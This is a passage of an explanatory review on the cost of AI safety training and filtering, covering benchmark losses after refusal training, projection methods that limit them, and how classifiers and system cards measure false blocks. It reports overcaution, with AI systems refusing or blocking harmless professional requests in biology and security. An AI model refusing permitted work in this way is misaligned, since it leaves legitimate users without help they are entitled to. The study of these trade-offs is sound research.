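### The safety tax on reasoning

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found larger losses in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Their main model, s1.1-32B, was a Qwen model that other researchers had trained to reason. Huang and colleagues trained it to imitate 1,000 answers to harmful questions, going through the set five times. They compared two sets of answers. DirectRefusal puts a short, fixed piece of reasoning before each refusal, while SafeChain uses long reasoning written by another model.

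The table shows accuracy in percent on competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500) and graduate-level science (GPQA). The last column shows the share of 1,000 harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 65.2 | 40.4 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 91.6 | 58.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
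| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 48.8 | 35.4 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 87.4 | 51.5 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on DirectRefusal halved the model's average score. It left the model worse on all three tests than Qwen had been before its reasoning training, so the safety training did more than undo that training. Training on SafeChain lowered scores much less, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions, so the two sets of answers did not restrict it equally.

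Results on two other reasoning models weaken the case that gains in safety cause the loss in ability. After training on SafeChain, LIMO-32B's GPQA score fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, even though its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. A DeepSeek model of the same size lost only 1 point on GPQA, while its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%.

### Why mathematics could suffer

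Training a model to refuse could change how it responds to mathematics problems, even if the refusals and the mathematics share no facts. A reasoning model solves hard problems by thinking at length, and DirectRefusal trains it to think briefly and stop. If the model carries this habit over to mathematics, it will answer before it has worked out the solution. This is entanglement in the broad sense, because the two tasks share a way of responding, but it doesn't depend on the restricted topic. Training the model to decline questions about stamp collecting in the same format might do just as much harm.

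Ordinary forgetting, which affects neural networks whenever they learn tasks one after another, is another possible cause. When a model trains only on refusals, nothing in the training corrects a change that happens to damage its mathematical ability. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, attribute much of the alignment tax to this kind of forgetting. They also list poor data, badly chosen training settings and tests that are sensitive to small changes as causes.

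A third explanation is that the training examples differ too much from what the model would have written. Huang and colleagues suggested this because the DeepSeek model lost little from training on the SafeChain answers, which a related DeepSeek model had written. The mathematics of training makes this plausible. When a model learns to imitate a text, training pushes up its internal score for each token with a strength proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that token. The push is about ten times as strong for a token with a probability of 1% as for one with a probability of 90% (0.99 versus 0.1). Unfamiliar text therefore tends to change the model more.

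### Rewriting the examples in the model's own words

Xie and colleagues tested this third explanation in February 2026. They prompted s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang and colleagues' main model, to restate the reasoning and answers from three safety datasets in its own words. If the model wrote more than 5,000 tokens or commented on the task instead of doing it, they kept the original text. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each original and each rewritten dataset.

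The untrained model averaged 57.8% on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. It responded safely to 38.3% of harmful prompts.

| Dataset | Reasoning score, original | Reasoning score, rewritten | Share of loss removed | Safe responses, original | Safe responses, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 77% | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 58% | 98.4 | 98.4 |
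| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 20% | 98.4 | 98.1 |

Rewriting removed between a fifth and three-quarters of the loss, and the comparison is fair because safety hardly changed. In s1.1-32B, it removed about 60%, with slightly weaker safety. In another test, Xie and colleagues kept the number of DirectRefusal examples at 600 and increased the rewritten share from none to all. Reasoning accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%, so the improvement can't come from using fewer examples.

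However, rewriting changes more than familiarity. It also replaces DirectRefusal's single fixed thought with varied ones, which might make the model less likely to learn to think only briefly. STAR-1 already had careful reasoning about each request, and rewriting helped it least. Xie and colleagues also report that the models whose answers to math problems changed most were the least accurate. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that starts getting problems wrong necessarily gives different answers.

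The model's reasoning score did not fall when Xie and colleagues trained a small set of added parameters, instead of all the model's parameters, on the rewritten DirectRefusal examples at a lower learning rate. The model scored 59.2% on reasoning, slightly above its starting score, and responded safely to 98.7% of harmful prompts. Training the same way on the original examples did not change any of the three safety scores, so it apparently taught the model nothing about refusing.

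The loss therefore ranged from 0 to 39 points with the same model and nearly the same level of safety. This supports the hypothesis that careless training causes most of the damage to unrelated abilities. But unfamiliar examples can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3 still lost ability during reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on answers it wrote itself.

### Projecting away the harmful part of an update

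Another way to reduce the loss is to keep the safety examples but change what the model learns from them. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) describes one such method, called NSPO.

Each layer of a model multiplies its input by a grid of weights, W. Before safety training, Niu and colleagues run 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code through the model, and collect the inputs to each layer in a table, K. They calculate which directions these inputs use and keep only the directions that the inputs hardly use at all, known as the *null space*. During training, they remove every other direction from each safety update, Δ. The remaining update has almost no effect on the collected inputs, so ΔK is close to zero and

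(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK ≈ WK

The layer's output on the protected examples therefore stays almost the same.

Suppose a layer has two weights and receives an algebra problem as (0, 1) and a harmful request as (0.6, 0.8). A safety update of (3, 4) changes the output for the harmful request by 5 and the output for the algebra problem by 4. The algebra problem uses only the second weight, so NSPO reduces the update to (3, 0). The algebra output no longer changes, but the output for the harmful request now changes by only 1.8, so the developer needs almost three times as many steps to get the same effect. If the harmful request had also been (0, 1), NSPO would have removed the whole update.

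Niu and colleagues applied NSPO to two models that already had some safety training. The table shows each model's original score and the change after NSPO, in points.

| Test | Llama 3 8B | Change | Qwen2.5 7B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.8 | −0.2 | 71.7 | 0.0 |
| Graduate-level knowledge (SuperGPQA) | 23.2 | −0.7 | 27.7 | 0.0 |
| Following instructions (AlpacaEval) | 96.2 | −2.9 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
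| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.4 | +1.0 | 81.7 | +0.3 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 27.6 | −0.5 | 74.8 | +0.3 |
| Olympiad problems (OlympiadBench) | 5.7 | −0.7 | 37.8 | +1.2 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 13.4 | +0.1 | 24.1 | 0.0 |

On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, Qwen's rate of harmful answers fell from 13.8% to 0.5%. Another safety method, W-DOOR, reached the same rate but cut Qwen's score on competition mathematics from 74.8% to 37.2%. BFPO, which mixes general examples into the safety data, preserved the scores about as well as projection, but Qwen still gave harmful answers to 11.3% of the HarmBench requests.

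When Niu and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning without projection or any other protection, general ability fell substantially. This is further evidence that a model can lose ability while training on its own answers.

### Protecting chosen abilities

Sun, Zhang and colleagues' method, OGPSA, protects a model's performance on chosen sets of examples instead of the output of every layer. They use about 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones. They calculate the gradient for each set, then subtract from each safety gradient g the part that lies along these directions. For a single direction u of length 1, the result is

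g − (g · u)u

With two sets, the method first makes their directions perpendicular, then subtracts the part of the update that lies along each. A small step in the remaining direction leaves the error on both sets roughly unchanged.

The directions shift as the model trains, so Sun, Zhang and colleagues recalculate them every 5 or 30 steps, depending on the type of training. In one test on Qwen, safety training lowered accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from 3.3% to 1.6%. Projection with recalculated directions restored it to 3.4%, but with directions calculated only once, the score was 1.5%.

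They tested the method in two stages of safety training, first imitation and then learning from pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows the change in points from each original model's score.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | Llama 3.1 8B, projected | Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary | Qwen2.5 7B, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | −1.6 | +1.4 | −2.8 | −0.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | +4.0 | +5.1 | −3.2 | −2.9 |
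| General knowledge (MMLU) | −2.1 | −1.1 | −1.4 | −2.9 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | −24.0 | −9.6 | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Choosing the better answer (HHH) | −2.1 | −1.6 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Misleadingly worded tasks (AdvGLUE) | −11.8 | −2.6 | −10.6 | −5.2 |

On Qwen, projection removed almost all of the loss in instruction following and about half the loss on misleadingly worded tasks, while safety stayed about the same. However, MMLU scores fell further with projection than without it. The Llama results are less clear because projection also left the model less restricted. It gave safe responses to 46% of the harmful prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, compared with 59% after ordinary training.

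The recovery in SimpleQA score also depends on which abilities the developer protects. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues protected only helpfulness in Qwen, the score recovered only to 1.9%, and when they protected only truthfulness, it reached 3.2%. A developer who leaves out an ability can't count on the method to preserve it, just as an unlearning method may damage a neighbouring subject missing from the retain set.

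### Projecting only when the goals conflict

OGPSA removes the shared part of an update even when that part would have improved the protected ability. The method in *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains on safety and reasoning examples together and compares the two gradients at each step. It subtracts the conflicting part of the safety update only if the update would make reasoning worse.

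They applied the method to three DeepSeek reasoning models. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after training.

| Test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30.0 → 33.3 | 56.7 → 56.7 | 66.7 → 70.0 |
| MATH-500 | 79.8 → 77.8 | 92.8 → 93.1 | 94.0 → 93.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.3 → 13.9 | 39.8 → 33.7 | 50.0 → 51.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 65.2 → 72.0 | 89.6 → 90.2 | 88.4 → 90.2 |
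| MMLU | 41.4 → 40.0 | 48.6 → 50.4 | 67.7 → 64.6 |
| Average | 45.9 → 47.4 | 65.5 → 64.8 | 73.4 → 73.8 |

They also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, and its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. The averages barely changed, so the method avoided most of the damage that Huang and colleagues had found. Some individual scores still fell. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 6 points in programming.

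The training included mathematics and programming problems, so what the model learned from them may hide some of the loss. To measure the effect of projection itself, Sun, Liu and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model without it. That model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH-500 and 1.2 points lower on LiveCodeBench. Projection made up for the small loss in mathematics but recovered little of the loss in programming.

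The method also favours reasoning examples that conflict least with the safety update, so that projection removes less of that update. This may be a drawback, because the examples that conflict most get the least protection, and safety training would probably damage those most.

### What it means if the loss disappears

In these experiments, changing the direction of the updates by projection seems to prevent most of the damage to mathematics and general knowledge without making the model less safe, so whatever overlap caused that damage was avoidable. This doesn't identify the cause, because projection removes the part of an update that would harm mathematics, whether the harm comes from entanglement, unfamiliar examples or ordinary forgetting.

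Projection can also preserve general ability by giving up some safety. When Niu and colleagues increased the number of protected examples from 500 to 2,000, the models kept more general ability but became less safe, as in the two-weight example. In Young's theory, too, protecting a capability limits how much safety can improve when the two overlap. An experimenter who looked only at mathematics scores could see that less ability was lost without noticing that the restriction was also weaker.

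A loss that remains after projection might reflect intrinsic overlap, but it could also come from a poor choice of protected examples or from updates too large for the approximation to hold. Most of these losses vary too much between models to look intrinsic. After projection, Llama was 9.6 points worse at following precise instructions, while Qwen was only 0.4 points worse. With SAVeR², LiveCodeBench programming scores fell for the 7-billion-parameter model but rose slightly for the smaller and larger ones.

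Refusals of harmless requests are harder to eliminate. SAVeR² training left the 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics intact but raised its average refusal rate for harmless prompts on three tests from 4.7% to 47.7%. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22.3%, while the average safety score fell from 99% to 96%. Xie and colleagues saw a similar effect after training s1.1-7B on just 10 examples from DirectRefusal. Its rate of safe responses rose from 38% to 89%, but its refusal rate for harmless XSTest questions rose from 0% to 48%. These harmless requests are close to the restricted ones, which is where the entanglement hypothesis predicts most of the damage.

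These studies test the entanglement hypothesis only indirectly, because they train models to refuse harmful requests in general and rarely compare topics. Mushtaq and colleagues did compare two topics, using unlearning to remove refusals on each, and MMLU scores barely changed in either case. A direct test would train copies of one model, each to refuse questions about a single topic: virology, an imaginary author or stamp collecting. Each copy would train on the same number of refusals, written in its own words, until all the copies refused equally often. If mathematics scores fell by the same amount in every copy, the cause would be the refusal training itself. If medicine scores fell only in the copy that refused virology, the topic would matter too.

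## What do users of deployed models lose when a dangerous topic is restricted?

A separate filter leaves the model unchanged, so users lose something only when it blocks a harmless request or adds to the computing that each answer needs. Both losses can be small on average but large for a virologist, or for an engineer who looks for security holes to fix.

### Input and output classifiers

Anthropic has used separate classifiers for requests (*input classifiers*) and answers (*output classifiers*). It trains them on examples built from a *constitution*, a set of written rules about which content in a subject to allow or block.

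*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test on 5,000 random conversations from Anthropic's chat service. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. The extra computing applies to questions on unrelated topics, such as algebra, as much as to questions about viruses.

Checking in two stages reduces the computation needed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four designs. The most computationally efficient one starts with a *linear probe*, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and sends only suspicious conversations to a larger classifier. Suppose the larger classifier uses 20% as much computation as writing the answer, and the probe sends it 5% of requests. Checking then adds an average of 1% to the computation, plus the tiny amount the probe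 uses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes this design's refusal rate as acceptable, based on its first week in use.

### How a low average can hide a high rate

A classifier makes most of its mistakes on requests close to the restricted topic, so people who work on or near that topic get most of the false blocks. The numbers below are invented and cover a million harmless requests.

| Subject of the request | Requests | Blocked | Share blocked |
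|---|---|---|---|
| Virology research | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Software and network security | 8,000 | 1,600 | 20% |
| Everything else | 990,000 | 990 | 0.1% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 3,590 | 0.36% |

The overall rate is about the same as the increase Anthropic measured. But a virologist who sends 20 requests a day would have 10 of them blocked, while someone who sends as many requests about other subjects would have one blocked every 50 days. If users also sent 100 dangerous requests and the filter blocked 95 of them, about 97% of all the requests it blocked would still be harmless.

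The average false-block rate over all traffic is therefore a poor measure of the rate for any small group. If virologists send 0.38% of all requests, a filter could block every one of them and still have an overall false-block rate of 0.38%. A random sample of 5,000 requests like those in the table would contain only about 10 on virology, too few to estimate their false-block rate with any precision.

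The average rate of wrongly blocked requests can't test the entanglement hypothesis either. A filter for one imaginary author might also wrongly block 0.36% of requests by misfiring at random, but those requests wouldn't be ones that any particular profession depends on.

### Refusal rates in system cards

Developers publish some refusal rates in *system cards*, the documents that describe how they tested a model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two versions of one model. Fable, which is open to everyone, has strong filters for biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser filters and is open only to vetted users.

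The table gives results, in percent, on harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The chat service adds a standing prompt with safety instructions.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, no prompt | The same, chat service | Harmless requests refused, no prompt | The same, chat service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67 | 99.53 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Fable 5 | 96.94 | 99.54 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
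| Opus 5 | 96.34 | 98.54 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67 | 99.20 | 0.59 | 1.54 |

The safety instructions made every model more careful with harmful requests, but every model also refused more harmless ones. The refusal rate for harmless requests always rose by less than one percentage point, so by this measure users lose little when the models themselves are cautious.

Anthropic ran these tests without its production safeguards, so the rates leave out the effect of the filters, which can be very large. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 with its filters refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by Vals AI, an independent model-testing company. The two sets of questions differ, but a difference in difficulty could hardly explain the gap between 0.01% and nearly 100%.

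OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests and adds fewer needless warnings than earlier models, but OpenAI also ran these tests without the surrounding safeguards. OpenAI has warned that those safeguards may mistake legitimate work for cyber misuse, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Neither company's overall figures separate biology from cybersecurity, or either from a narrower prohibition, such as one on reproducing song lyrics. Without that breakdown, readers can't tell from system cards whether entangled topics cause more false refusals than isolated ones.

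### Benchmark scores with and without the filters

Benchmark scores give a better idea of what the filters block. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Developers who accessed the model directly got a refusal unless they had turned on this *fallback*.

Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the questions that the filters blocked and once with refusals counted as wrong answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score was 93.18% with the fallback and 55.56% without it. Opus 4.8 must have supplied the difference, so the filters blocked at least 37.6% of the questions. On Vals AI's overall index, the same change lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so an evaluator who looked only at that index would have missed the loss in science.

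When a blocked request falls back to an older model, the user loses only the difference between the two models. That difference is small for exam questions that the older model can also answer, but it should be larger for work at the limit of what the best model can do. The two versions of Anthropic's model differ only in their safeguards, so comparing their scores gives an estimate of the loss. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks. Some of the 5-point gap may come from tasks that Anthropic meant to block, so apart from chance variation, it is an upper estimate of the loss on tasks that Anthropic did not mean to block.

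The gap was much smaller on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 74.6% for the current Fable and 75.3% for the current Mythos. The margin of error on this test was about 4 points for earlier models, so the 0.7-point difference could be noise. Either the filters were rarely triggered, or the older models that handled the filtered tasks did nearly as well.

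On offensive cybersecurity tests, the filters activated so consistently that, according to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. That loss is mostly intended, because the tests measure skills the restriction is meant to block, such as turning a software flaw into a working attack.

### Which professional requests get blocked?

Anthropic deliberately released Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology. Anthropic accepted that many harmless requests would be blocked because it considered misuse potentially catastrophic.

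Anthropic reported in August 2026 that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% after it rewrote the classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier. Users could now get Fable's help understanding symptoms, interpreting laboratory results and learning biology. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, and Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

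The 85% reduction is also an average, and a small group of users may not have benefited from it. Suppose the filter had been blocking 1,000 harmless requests a day, 900 from patients and students and 100 from researchers. Letting through 850 of the requests from patients and students would cut the total by 85% without helping any researchers. In its later announcement of Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes the reduction as applying to elementary biology and medical questions.

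The remaining blocks are in the part of biology where useful and dangerous work overlap most. Anthropic gives two examples. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom. A better classifier can recognize that a question about a blood test is harmless, but it can't determine why someone wants to grow a virus.

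Attack and defense also overlap in security work, but Anthropic found a practical way to separate some of it. Defenders usually have a program's *source code*, the version programmers write, while attackers often have only the *compiled binary*, the version a computer runs. Fable 5.1 will search source code for security flaws but not binaries. This lets defenders do part of their work without having to prove their intentions, though Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to examine a binary.

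Anthropic says that its new cybersecurity filters should interrupt users of its programming tool about 60% less often per session than Fable 5's previous filters did. Requests for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its own systems, still go to a weaker model. OpenAI's restrictions are similar. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra would review code for security but not create exploits.

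The reductions of 85% and 60% don't show whether biologists or security engineers are worse off. One is a drop in fallbacks across Anthropic's products, the other is a drop in interruptions per programming session, and the starting rate isn't given for either.

Users of a more capable model may also face more false blocks. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5, but more than the less capable Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because of Fable 5.1's stronger cyber abilities. Users also lose more from each false block when the model is more capable, because it could have helped them more.

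Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these blocks (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). His business benefits when customers use several models, so this is weak evidence of how many would leave Claude. Claude Opus 4.7's high refusal rate in RefusalBench is more direct evidence of what researchers face, though it comes from very few harmless prompts.

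### Vetted access

If two people send the same words for different reasons, a developer can tell the people apart only by learning something about them. Anthropic does this through a Life Sciences Verification Program and a Cyber Verification Program, which loosen safeguards for approved professionals in their own field and leave the other safeguards in place. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers who protect critical infrastructure access to Astra's full cybersecurity abilities. The group included the US government and companies that OpenAI declined to name, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI planned to widen defensive access afterwards through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

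Vetting can restore most of what users lose on topics close to the restricted one, but it may cover few people. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, only a set of US organisations could use it. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company had expanded both programmes by November. A medical student or a volunteer who maintains free software may have a legitimate question but no institution to vouch for them.

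OpenAI also uses information about users to tighten restrictions. It trained Astra to be more cautious, over a broader range of dual-use subjects, with users flagged as potentially high risk. In principle, this lets OpenAI keep the rules looser for everyone else, but wrongly flagged users get a worse experience.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

When a system refuses or blocks requests, users get either a full answer or none. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as its safety rules allow, whereas earlier models had learned to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent.

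Under that approach, small changes in wording affected the model's response too much. Yuan and colleagues asked the older model o3 for the electrical details needed to set off a firework composition remotely. The model gave them in full when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when the request opened by asking how to light the material. GPT-5 withheld the numbers even when the request was worded neutrally. It pointed to professional standards and offered a circuit template without values.

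The training has two stages. First, the model learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a *safe completion* that stays general, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each answer for helpfulness, h, and safety, s, both from 0 to 1, and multiplies them:

reward = h × s

Suppose a student asks how to engineer a viral vector. The scores below are invented.

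| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full laboratory procedure | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation with some risky details | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Explanation of the principles only | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The model does best by explaining the principles, and it doesn't have to guess who is asking.

Safe completion should help most where harmless and harmful requests look alike. If 99 students and one would-be attacker send the same question, a model that decides whether to refuse based on the user's apparent intent has to either refuse all 100 or answer them all in full, including the attacker. A safe completion gives everyone the explanation but leaves out the procedure. The gain is smaller on an isolated topic, because a model can usually tell which requests to refuse and answer the rest in full.

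To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in safety training. They gave both about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and used another model to grade the answers. Safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer, while safety on clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts stayed about the same. On a scale from 1 to 4, helpfulness rose slightly for harmless and dual-use prompts and by more than a point for malicious ones.

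The safety result fits the prediction, but helpfulness rose most on prompts where the user's intent seemed clearest. One reason is that a bare refusal scores 1 for helpfulness, so the refusal-trained model had the most room to improve on prompts it usually refused. The grader also tended to label some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious. The helpfulness averages include only safe answers, so they cover somewhat different sets of prompts for the two models.

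On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two versions were equally safe, and safe-completion training raised helpfulness by about half a point. Some of those prompts were harmless and only sounded dangerous, but the half-point gain covers the whole set, so it doesn't measure how often the models refused harmless prompts. Among answers that broke the rules, 14.7% of GPT-5's posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's, though those two models differ in many ways besides their safety training.

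Human reviewers agreed with the automatic grader. In comparisons on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they found the safe-completion version more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained version 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, and 87% of the refusal-trained version's. Yuan and colleagues chose reviewers with a good record on office-type work, who may be more easily satisfied by a general explanation than a virologist would be.

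A safe completion can be less useful to a professional than the answer an earlier model gave. A licensed fireworks engineer got the figures from o3 but would get only general guidance from GPT-5. Safe completions are more useful to a student who wants to understand gene therapy than to a researcher who needs the procedure, and the researcher would still have to apply for vetted access.

An input filter can also prevent the model from giving a safe completion. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request, it never reached the model, so the user's answer depended on whether an older model was available as a fallback and how well that model handled the question.
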